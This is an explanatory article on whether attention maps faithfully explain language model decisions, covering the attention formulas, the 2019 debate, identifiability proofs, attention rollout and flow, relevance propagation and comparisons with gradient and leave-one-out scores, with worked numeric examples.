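# Attention maps as explanations of language model decisions, and how reliable they are

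## Attention weights, and what it takes to explain a decision

As a language model processes a text, it computes attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much the representation at one word position draws on the representations at others. An attention map colours the words by these weights, darker for larger. People often want to know which words made a model decide as it did, and the map seems to show them. Researchers began publishing such maps in 2014, and since 2019 a series of papers has disputed whether they explain anything.

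Researchers disagree about whether a large attention weight on a token shows that the token was a reason for the model's decision. Nobody disputes the weights themselves, which anyone with access to the model's internals can extract exactly, with almost no extra computation.

### From text to weights

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Common words have their own token, while rare or misspelt words usually break into several. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, 512 in the first transformer's base version) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

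A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts a vector into probabilities for the next token if it generates text, or for the possible labels if it is a classifier.

For the attention step, the model multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve only for matching. The value is the content that a position passes on. In matrix form, with the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d_k$ for the number of components in a query, the whole step is

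$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

For a single position $i$ this comes to a score for every position $j$, then a weight, then a weighted sum:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j.$$

The middle formula is the softmax, which makes every score positive and divides each by the total, so the weights for one position sum to 1. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, notes that this "scaled dot-product" form remains in wide use.

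Suppose a text has three tokens, "terrible film overall", and we want the attention weights for the last one. If $d_k$ is 4, the scores are the dot products divided by 2.

| Token | Dot product | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | dark |
| film | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | pale |
| overall | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | almost none |

If the values were single numbers, say −3, 0 and 1, the output would be about −1.9. The attention map consists of the last two columns and omits the values, although the output depends on them as much as on the weights.

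Because of the softmax, attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. The weights must also sum to 1, so a map cannot show that nothing in the text was relevant. In current models, much of the weight goes to an "attention sink", often the first token, regardless of the text.

The contrast between the colours also depends partly on a design choice. Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the weights in the same example would be 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the contrast would be much stronger. Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients, the slopes from which the model learns, almost vanish. Vectors with more components tend to produce larger scores, because the dot product of a query and a key has variance $d_k$ if their components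 are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

Text generators add a mask that sets the score of every position after the current token to minus infinity, so its weight becomes 0. Because only the last token of a prompt can attend to the whole prompt, its weights are the natural ones to show in an attention map.

The description so far covers one attention head. A transformer layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and weights, and joins their outputs. The basic 2017 model had 8 heads of 64 components in each layer and 6 layers in its encoder, the half that processes the source sentence. For a sentence of 20 tokens, the encoder alone computes 48 grids of 400 weights, or 19,200 weights in total. A coloured sentence shows only one value per token, so whoever draws it has to pick a head, average, or combine layers in some other way, and different choices can give different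 pictures of the same decision.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why instructions not to use a given word backfire, averaging attention weights over heads and layers at the moment of decision. Among the hardest cases, the forbidden word received a mean share of 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it complied. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. Attention may have had nothing to do with the failures, but the average could also have hidden a single head that mattered. The paper cautions that attention weights are "a *routing* signal, not a direct indicator of information use".

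### Where the practice came from

The first widely copied pictures of attention weights come from machine translation. Earlier neural systems encoded the source sentence as one fixed-length vector and did badly on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word of the translation. They drew the weights as a grid, with English words along one side, French words along the other, and each weight shown as a shade of grey.

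Most of the weight in the grids lay along the diagonal, as expected, since English and French word order largely agree. It left the diagonal where the languages differ. For "European Economic Area", the system matched "zone" with "Area", two words ahead, and then moved back one word at a time for "économique européenne". For "l'homme", it correctly drew on both "the" and "man" to produce "l'", because the form of a French article depends on the word after it. Bahdanau and colleagues interpreted the weights as showing which source positions mattered more for each target word.

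Anyone who knows both languages can check whether a translation grid matches words with their translations, which isn't possible with most later pictures of attention. But this check doesn't show which words the system used, and it may have used others as well. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) cites a 2019 experiment by Ding and colleagues in which importance scores from other methods gave better word alignments than attention weights did.

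Researchers in text classification adopted the idea without the check. In *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) weighted the words within each sentence, then the sentences within each document. They printed customer reviews with sentence weights in red and word weights in blue, multiplying each word weight by the square root of its sentence weight so that highly weighted words in low-weighted sentences would stay visible. Words like "delicious" and "terrible" stood out. They wrote that the weights give "insight into which words and sentences contribute to the classification decision".

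Their evidence was that the weights vary sensibly with context. "Good" tended to get a low weight in one-star reviews and a higher one as the rating rose, and "bad" showed the reverse. This correlation between weights and ratings is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that the classifier's output depended on the weights. Their own results give some reason to doubt that it did. The same network with plain averaging, which weights all words and sentences equally, classified 67.0% of one set of Yelp reviews correctly, against 68.2% with learned weights. On Amazon reviews the figures were 62.9% and 63.6%. Most of the accuracy was therefore available without learned weights, but the attention version may still have used its weights, since a network trained without them is a different network.

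The habit of using attention maps to interpret models carried over to the transformer in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues mention as a side benefit that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and their appendix has pictures of selected heads. One picture shows several heads in the fifth layer connecting "making" with the distant words "more difficult", and another shows two heads that appear to resolve what "its" refers to. The pictures are good evidence that such heads exist. The paper did not present them as the reason for any particular output, though people soon used similar pictures that way.

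### One attention layer, or many

Most of the 2019 argument was about a simpler machine than a transformer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied mainly classifiers built on a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word, here in both directions, and leaves a vector $h_t$ (a "hidden state") at each position $t$. A single attention layer sits on top:

$$h_\alpha=\sum_{t}\alpha_t h_t,\qquad \hat y=\sigma(\theta\cdot h_\alpha),$$

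where $\theta$ holds learned parameters and $\sigma$ turns the result into a prediction $\hat y$. There is one weight per word, no choice of head or layer, and the output depends on nothing except the weighted sum. If an attention map explains decisions anywhere, it ought to do so here.

The recurrent network has already processed the whole text, so the vector $h_t$ for "terrible" can also contain information about every other word. The weight of 0.67 applies to that mixture, but the map shows it on "terrible" alone. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused the problems they found.

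Transformers make the mixing worse because each layer mixes the output of the layer below again. Each layer also adds its input to its output through a "residual connection", so much of the information at a position passes upward without an attention weight. But attention maps are more promising in transformers in one respect, because attention is the only way information moves between positions. A recurrent network moves information from word to word regardless of its attention weights. Results from 2019 therefore don't automatically apply to transformers, whether they support attention maps or count against them.

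### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that are easy to confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people.

Plausibility and faithfulness can each occur without the other. Suppose a restaurant review classifier was trained on data in which nearly every review from Leeds was negative, and as a result it outputs "negative" for any text that contains the word "Leeds". For the review "Cold soup, rude waiter. Posted from Leeds.", a heatmap that colours "cold" and "rude" is plausible but unfaithful. One that colours only "Leeds" is faithful, but most people would take it for a glitch. Someone who sees the first heatmap will trust the classifier, even though it labels positive reviews that mention Leeds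 as negative.

Jacovi and Goldberg give a more serious example, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

They conclude from this distinction that tests of faithfulness should not ask people whether an explanation looks right. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. They think the claim that a design is "inherently interpretable", as is said of attention, needs the same testing as any other. They also think it is a mistake to give a yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it deviates from the model. They think it is more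 useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

Heatmaps can mislead when a decision depends on a combination of words, such as "not good", because giving each word its own number suggests that each contributes separately.

### Two rival measures of importance

In the Leeds case there is an obvious experiment: delete "Leeds" and run the classifier again. This is the leave-one-out score. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define it, for a text $x$ with predicted label $y$, as

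$$\text{LOO}_i=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i}),$$

where $f$ is the model's probability for the label and $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$. If the probability of "negative" falls from 0.97 to 0.50 without "Leeds" and to 0.96 without "cold", the scores are 0.47 and 0.01. A text of $n$ words needs $n$ extra runs of the model.

The gradient score replaces deletion with calculus. It measures how fast the output changes when the vector $x_i$ that represents word $i$ changes slightly:

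$$\text{Grad}_i=\lVert\nabla_{x_i} f(y\mid x)\rVert.$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model give the scores for all words. A common variant takes the dot product of the gradient with the word's own vector, which approximates the leave-one-out score with little computation. Bastings and Filippova stress that the plain gradient measures sensitivity, or how much the output would change if the word's vector changed, while the variant estimates how much the word as it stands contributed.

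Both scores follow the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight reflects only one step in the middle. Bastings and Filippova therefore argue that developers who want to know which words mattered should use a method designed for that purpose, and that attention supplies one number per word only by coincidence. The argument is strong, but it depends on the other methods being trustworthy, and they have faults too.

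Deleting a word produces text unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may drop because the text is odd and not because the word is missing. Deletion also misses words that provide the same evidence. If a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", removing either one may change nothing, so both score near zero although together they decide the case. Gradients fail where the output has levelled off. When the predicted probability is already close to 1, small changes barely affect it, even changes to the word that raised it that high.

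Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word from a question for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model still answered correctly, with its confidence rising from 0.78 to 0.91. When people answered questions from the same reading test that had been shortened this way, their scores fell from about 81 to 32. In another question, about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, the gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word, although nobody could answer without it. Feng and colleagues point out that the fault lies with the model. Its answer did not depend on the word, so the low score was accurate.

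A second finding is stronger evidence against the scores themselves. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, removing a single, supposedly unimportant word moved "advertisement" from the highest leave-one-out score to the lowest.

When attention disagrees with a gradient or leave-one-out score, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. Jain and Wallace, who used both scores as evidence against attention, say they do not regard them as ground truth.

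### What the evidence has to settle

The debate has grown far beyond its first two papers. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes a vast literature spread over several research areas, whose researchers communicate too little with each other. Much of the disagreement comes from people testing different things under the same name, so it helps to separate three questions.

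If attention weights track influence on the output, removing or changing a word with a large weight should affect the output more than doing the same to a word with a small one. The comparisons with gradient and leave-one-out scores provide evidence on this, as do experiments that remove the words a model attends to.

Jain and Wallace argue that if a very different set of attention weights leads to the same prediction, the original weights cannot be the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, answer that there can be more than one adequate account of what a model did, and that attention scores offer "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". They also object to swapping in weights that the trained model would never have computed. The disagreement is partly about what "explanation" should mean, and experiments will not settle that part.

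Another test is whether the map helps people predict the model's behaviour. People see an input with its heatmap and guess the output, or what the model would do with a changed input. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) lists this kind of prediction among the ways to rate how comprehensible an explanation is. It is the most practical of the tests and the easiest to misread. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with these heatmaps because they would learn to distrust the output when punctuation was coloured, but the colours would still have nothing to do with how the model reached that output.

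## What the mathematics of a transformer allows an attention weight to mean

Some objections to using attention maps as explanations follow from the formulas of a transformer and need no experiment. A head can give a token a large weight and still take almost nothing from it. The head could also have produced the same output with different weights, and in later layers its weights no longer apply to single words. Each of these objections has a reply that weakens it.

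### A large weight on a short vector

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by the token's attention weight and adds up the results, so a token's contribution depends on the length of its value vector as well as on its weight. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2. The first adds a vector of length 0.08 to the sum, and the second adds one of length 0.4. An attention map would colour the first token four times as strongly, although the second contributes five times as much.

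Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring this product instead of the weight. A head's output also passes through an output matrix before it joins the output of the other heads, so they combined the value step and the output step into one function $f$:

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O.$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector that enters the layer at position $j$, and $W^V$, $b^V$ and $W^O$ are learned. The score for a token is the length $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$.

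They tried this "norm-based analysis" on BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads that Google released in 2018. BERT attends to the text on both sides of each word, and its input format puts a separator token after each passage. Clark and colleagues (2019) had found that many heads give this token very large weights, but that changing those weights made no difference to BERT's guesses at hidden words. They suspected that a head puts its weight on the separator when the text contains nothing relevant to that head, because the weights must sum to 1 even then.

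Kobayashi and colleagues analyzed 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and found that the separator contributes very little despite its large weights. Its vector tends to be shorter where its weight is larger (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token at the start of the input and −0.25 for commas and full stops. An attention map with a dark separator therefore shows the weight accurately but is misleading about how much the separator contributes. The attention sinks of current models may be misleading in the same way.

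The case against weights is much weaker for ordinary words. For all other tokens the correlation between weight and vector length was −0.06, and in an average head the lengths had a standard deviation of about 22% of their mean. Variation of that size would not reverse the order of two tokens with weights of 0.67 and 0.24, but it could easily reverse 0.30 and 0.25. Lengths vary more in some heads, and in the most variable one the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. Lengths also varied systematically with word frequency. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and position down the frequency list), while the weights had almost no relation to frequency. BERT thus reduces the contribution of common words through their shorter vectors, which an attention map does not show.

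Kobayashi and colleagues also extracted word alignments from a German-to-English translation system and got more accurate ones from the norms than from the weights alone. So some of the poor alignments that Ding and colleagues got from attention in 2019 may be due to leaving out the value vectors.

The norm also ignores direction. If two tokens have weights of 0.5 each and value vectors (2, 0) and (−2, 0), each weighted vector has a norm of 1, but the two sum to zero. A long vector can also point in a direction that the later layers don't use.

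### Different weights, same output

If a head's values for three tokens are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, weights of (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) and (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) both give an output of 2. The first attention map mainly highlights the middle token, and the second mainly highlights the other two. The later layers receive only the weighted sum, so the prediction is the same in both cases.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this is the normal situation for long inputs. Write the head's output for all positions as $AT$, where $A$ holds the attention weights, one row per position, and $T$ holds the value vectors after the output matrix, one row per token. Adding a matrix $\tilde A$ to the weights changes nothing if

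$$(A+\tilde A)\,T=AT,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \tilde A\,T=0.$$

The row vectors that $T$ sends to zero form its left null space. Each row of $T$ comes from a value vector with $d_v$ components, so at most $d_v$ of the rows can be linearly independent. For an input of $d_s$ tokens, the null space therefore has at least $d_s-d_v$ dimensions. BERT's value vectors have 64 components, so for an input of 128 tokens, the weights for any one position can change in at least 64 independent directions without affecting the output.

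Attention weights must sum to 1 and cannot be negative, and Brunner and colleagues accounted for both constraints in their proof. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 removes one dimension, which leaves at least $d_s-d_v-1$. Requiring them to be non-negative limits how far they can move but doesn't fix them, because the softmax makes every weight positive and so leaves room for at least a small step. With the values 1, 2 and 3, the only available direction is (1, −2, 1). Weights of (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) give an output of 2.1, and they can move as far as (0.45, 0, 0.55) one way or (0, 0.9, 0.1) the other without changing the output.

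Sometimes, when a head puts all its weight on one token, no other weights can give the same output. For example, (1, 0, 0) are the only permissible weights that give an output of 1. As weights concentrate, the range of alternatives can shrink to almost nothing, so the result is weakest for some of the sharpest attention maps.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) raises a stronger objection. The model computes its weights from queries and keys, which can't produce every set of weights. Suppose queries and keys are single numbers and the three keys, like the values, are 1, 2 and 3. For a query $q$, the scores are $q$, $2q$ and $3q$, so the softmax makes each weight $e^q$ times the one before it. The only such weights that give an output of 2 are (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so neither of the two maps above is possible.

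This example holds the keys fixed, which is stricter than what Bhardwaj and colleagues required. They let both queries and keys change, and required only that any alternative weights be the softmax of a score matrix with rank at most $d_k$, the number of components in each query and key. Brunner and colleagues had not imposed this condition, and Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggested, though still not unique in general. They also confirmed part of that proof. In a one-layer model trained on film reviews, the rank of $T$ grew with review length up to 64 tokens and then stopped. To address the non-uniqueness, they proposed shorter keys, or value vectors as long as the word vectors, and reported no loss of accuracy on ten text classification datasets.

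For a given input, a model computes exactly one set of attention weights. The non-uniqueness theorem means only that one couldn't work them out from the head's output. This matters if a faithful explanation has to support a statement of the form "had the weights been different, the prediction would have been different", as Naim and Asher (2024) hold in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*. They point out that such a statement can sometimes fail harmlessly. A film review may contain several favourable passages, any one of which would have been enough for a favourable label if the model had given it a high weight. Experiments are needed to determine how often trained classifiers keep their predictions when researchers substitute other weights.

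Brunner and colleagues also proposed "effective attention", which removes the null-space component from each row of weights, leaving only the part that affects the output. For BERT, effective and ordinary attention are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and become less correlated as the text gets longer. Effective attention doesn't show the peak at the separator token that ordinary attention has in the middle layers. This agrees with the norm-based result, which is reassuring because the two calculations are quite different.

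However, effective attention is an imperfect replacement for the attention map, because a token can have a large effective weight even if the head did not attend to it. With the values 1, 2 and 3, every set of weights that gives an output of 2 has the effective attention (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These numbers don't sum to 1, and the third is the largest even if the head gave all its weight to the second token. Real heads have many more components per value, so the distortion should be milder, but it can still occur.

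Naim and Asher tried to fix this by subtracting only the component whose removal also leaves the sum of the weights unchanged. The resulting weights sum to 1, but Naim and Asher are wrong to claim they have proved that the weights are never negative and so form a probability distribution. For the values 1, 2 and 3 and weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), their projection gives about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

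### Positions that hold many words

In the first layer, a head's weight on position 5 applies to the fifth token. In later layers, it applies to the vector that earlier layers have produced at position 5, which can also include information from other tokens.

Brunner and colleagues measured how quickly the original word fades in BERT. They took the gradient of the vector $e_j^l$ at position $j$ after layer $l$ with respect to each input token's vector $x_i$, and divided its length by the total for all tokens:

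$$c_{ij}^{\,l}=\frac{\lVert\partial e_j^l/\partial x_i\rVert}{\sum_k\lVert\partial e_j^l/\partial x_k\rVert}.$$

Across 408 examples averaging 58 tokens, the median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The position's own token was always the largest contributor in the first three layers, but by the last two, another token contributed more at 30% of positions.

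Those figures are less damaging to attention maps than they sound. If all 58 tokens contributed equally, each would contribute 1.7%, so 10.7% is still a large share. Much of the remainder comes from close neighbours, so a map drawn from a late layer may often be off by only a few words. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover the original token from the last layer's vectors, choosing among the tokens of the same text, and it was right 93% of the time. The vectors therefore still carry the word's identity, but this doesn't show that BERT's heads used that part of the vector when they attended to the position.

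### Tracing attention back to the words

If positions mix at known rates, one can try to undo the mixing. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to do so from the attention weights alone. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer into one matrix $W$ and allowing for the residual connection around the attention step. They assume that the two routes count equally:

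$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with 1 for a position's link to itself and 0 elsewhere. "Attention rollout" treats each entry of $A$ as the proportion of information that passes along a link. It multiplies the proportions along every path from a late position back to an input token and adds up the paths, which amounts to multiplying the matrices of all the layers.

Consider a text of two tokens, "terrible film", and a model with two layers. Each row lists where a position gets its information, with "terrible" first:

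$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.8&0.2\end{pmatrix},\quad A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix},\quad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rollout is

$$A_2A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.50&0.50\\0.30&0.70\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the model makes its decision from the second position. The last layer's attention map gives "terrible" 0.8 and "film" 0.2, while rollout gives them 0.30 and 0.70. The order reverses because the first position had already received much of its content from "film" in the first layer, and half of the second position's own vector passes directly to the next layer.

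"Attention flow" treats the same entries as capacities and computes the largest possible flow from the late position to each token. The smallest capacity along a path limits how much that path can carry. In the example, "terrible" can receive 0.4 through the first position and 0.1 through the second, for a total of 0.5, while "film" can receive 0.4 and 0.6, for a total of 1.0. The flows for different tokens don't sum to 1 because each is computed separately, using the full capacity of the network.

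Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small 6-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They compared the methods' scores with gradient scores and with the effect of replacing each token with a placeholder. They repeated the gradient comparison on DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) trained to classify sentiment. The table gives average rank correlations.

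| Score | Verb task, placeholder | Verb task, gradient | Sentiment, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout, last layer | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow, last layer | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

On the verb task, both methods match the placeholder scores far better than last-layer attention does. But plain attention from the first layer, where each position still holds its own word, does nearly as well as rollout. On sentiment, no method agrees usefully with the gradient. It would be rash to generalize about attention maps from a small model on a grammar task, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that their methods make "many simplifying assumptions".

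The biggest assumption behind rollout and flow is that attention weights measure how much information moves. Both methods leave out the value vectors, so a separator token with a large weight counts in full even if its value vector is short. They also leave out the feed-forward layers. Because they use no negative numbers, they cannot represent one word cancelling another. A more recent study of rollout, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrices encode, not for what happens to the model's vectors.

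Text generators mask attention to later tokens, so early tokens have more chances to pass information on. Abnar and Zuidema expected both methods to favour early tokens unless one corrects for this. *AtMan* (2023), which introduces a competing method based on manipulating attention, tried an adapted rollout on a generator that takes images and text. It found large artefacts at the last two image positions rather than the first, possibly also because of the mask. Attention flow was too slow to try on large models. Its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the text multiplies the time by 16.

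### Relevance propagation

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, objected that rollout gives the same result whichever label one asks about. For a review classifier, it colours the same words as reasons for "positive" and as reasons for "negative". Their method begins at the output, gives the chosen label a relevance of 1, and passes this relevance back through the layers. In an ordinary layer with inputs $x_j$ and learned weights $w_{ji}$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

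$$R_j=\sum_i\frac{x_j w_{ji}}{\sum_{j'}x_{j'}w_{j'i}}\,R_i.$$

The sums include only the positive contributions. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to an output with relevance 1, they receive relevance 0.75 and 0.25, which still add up to 1.

Two operations in a transformer cause problems for this scheme. At a residual connection, the model may add 100 and −99 to get 1, and the unrestricted rule would then assign relevances of 100 and −99. Their total is correct, but the individual values grow very large over many layers. In the attention step, the model multiplies weights by values, and the rule assigns the full relevance to each factor, which doubles the total. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the relevances of the two inputs to each operation so that they sum to the relevance available. In the residual example, the inputs get about 0.503 and 0.497.

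For each layer $b$, the method then multiplies the relevance $R^{(b)}$ of every attention weight by the gradient $\nabla A^{(b)}$ of the label's score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the heads. The matrices go into a product as in rollout:

$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+\mathbb{E}_h\big[(\nabla A^{(b)}\odot R^{(b)})^+\big],\qquad C=\bar A^{(1)}\bar A^{(2)}\cdots\bar A^{(B)}.$$

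The resulting heatmap takes account of value vectors, feed-forward steps and the label, all of which rollout ignores, so it is no longer an attention map. It still discards negative contributions, so a word that counted against the label gets no colour of its own, and averaging the heads can still hide what a single head did. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of such methods, says the method's main limitation is that it needs the model's internals and "careful bookkeeping" through every component.

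In the one test on text, Chefer and colleagues compared the tokens each method ranked most relevant in film reviews with the passages people had marked as reasons for the rating. Their method matched those passages better than rollout or plain attention did, which is evidence of plausibility. Their experiments on images, which a transformer processes as a sequence of small patches, are a better test of faithfulness. They hid the most relevant pixels first and averaged the classifier's accuracy as they hid more. Average accuracy, where lower is better, was 17.0% for their method, 20.1% for rollout and 24.0% for plain attention. When they hid the least relevant pixels first, where higher is better, the averages were 54.2%, 53.1% and 45.6%.

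Rollout comes fairly close, at least on images. A variant of the new method that used only the last layer reached 18.0% and 52.4%. Chefer and colleagues attribute most of their advantage to combining relevance with gradients. On this evidence, correcting for the mixing of positions mattered less than knowing the direction and strength of each weight's effect on the label.

### A model simple enough to solve

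Researchers usually compare attention with other scores by computing both on a trained model. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) instead derived formulas for the scores in a simplified transformer to show where they differ. They use "post-hoc" for methods applied to a finished model from outside its attention step, such as gradients or removing words.

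Their model classifies a text as positive or negative. It has a single layer with $K$ heads, and each head uses only the query of a classification token. A final linear layer $W_\ell$ turns each head's output into a number, and the model averages these numbers:

$$f(x)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}W_\ell^{(i)}\sum_t\alpha_t^{(i)}v_t^{(i)}.$$

A positive $f(x)$ means the text is positive. The value vectors come directly from the words, so there is no mixing, and any gap between attention and the other scores must have another cause.

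For one head with query $q$, and with $W_v$ and $W_k$ for the matrices that produce values and keys, the gradient with respect to the vector $e_t$ of word $t$ is

$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\alpha_t\left[W_v^{\top}W_\ell^{\top}+\frac{W_\ell\big(v_t-\sum_s\alpha_s v_s\big)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W_k^{\top}q\right].$$

Changing a word's vector changes its value, which produces the left-hand term in the brackets. It also changes the word's key, and therefore its attention weight, which produces the right-hand term. The attention weight multiplies both terms, so a word with almost no attention has almost no gradient. This explains why attention and gradient scores correlate to some extent. But the brackets also contain the final layer, which can reverse or cancel a word's effect.

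For example, the three tokens "terrible film overall" might have attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and values of −3, 0 and 1. If the final layer doesn't change these values, the tokens contribute −2.0, 0 and 0.09 to the output of −1.9. "Film" has more than twice the attention weight of "overall" but contributes nothing, and the attention map doesn't show that the contributions of "terrible" and "overall" have opposite signs.

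A word's contribution to the sum can differ from its effect on the output. Deleting "film" makes the softmax share its weight between the other two words, which raises the weight of "terrible" to 0.88 and lowers the output from −1.9 to −2.5. So although "film" added nothing to the sum, it made the output less negative by drawing weight away from "terrible". Its weight of 0.24 and its contribution of 0 do not reflect this effect, but the right-hand term of the gradient does, because the value of "film" differs from the weighted average.

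Lopardo and colleagues also derived the scores of LIME, a method that replaces many random sets of words with a placeholder, records the model's outputs and fits a linear formula to them. For one head and a text with no repeated words, the coefficient for the word at position $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t\approx\tfrac32\,W_\ell\,(\alpha_t v_t-\alpha'_t v'_t),$$

where $\alpha'_t$ and $v'_t$ are the placeholder's weight and value. LIME thus compares what the word adds with what the placeholder would add in the same position. The result has a sign, and it depends on the choice of placeholder, which is a weakness of LIME that the formula makes visible.

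In one example from Lopardo and colleagues, every method gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the word's vector marked it as negative. Average and maximum attention were the only methods that ranked "popular" highest. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods give more useful insights than attention weights alone. This is hard to dispute for their model, because its output also depends on value vectors and a final layer, which the attention weights leave out.

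It is less clear how far this carries over to real transformers, because the model has one layer, no feed-forward step and no residual connections. Lopardo and colleagues regard the residual connections as easy to add, but warn that approximation errors could build up over several layers and that the link between attention and gradients may not hold in deeper models. The LIME formula also assumes long texts, though it worked well for texts of a few dozen tokens and for texts with repeated words. As a check, they trained a six-layer classifier and compared its first-layer attention with LIME on a single negative review. The correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. They take this as a sign of a significant relationship, but one review is too little evidence to tell.

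## Experiments that compare attention with other importance scores and replace the weights

In 2019, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with other importance scores on thousands of texts. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree at least roughly with other measures of which words mattered, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They found that neither usually held.

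Their recurrent network was a bidirectional LSTM, which learns what to keep and what to discard as it processes a text. None of their classifiers was a transformer, so the results apply directly only to an older kind of model.

Seven of their datasets had two labels. Two were for telling positive from negative film reviews, one using single sentences and the other full reviews. Two more were for telling hockey posts from baseball posts and world news from business news. Another was for finding tweets that report side effects of drugs. The other two used hospital discharge summaries, one to identify patients with diabetes and the other to tell chronic from acute anaemia. Four more datasets consisted of questions about a text. The last was for deciding whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average text had 8 tokens in the simplest question set and 2,188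 in the anaemia summaries.

### Agreement with gradient and leave-one-out scores

Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by another score, and compared the two rankings with a measure called Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of words and checks whether both rankings put the same word first. If $C$ pairs are in the same order and $D$ pairs are in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

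$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Suppose the words in "terrible film overall" have attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and gradient scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The two rankings agree on the order of two pairs of words and disagree on the order of "film" and "overall", so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 1/3.

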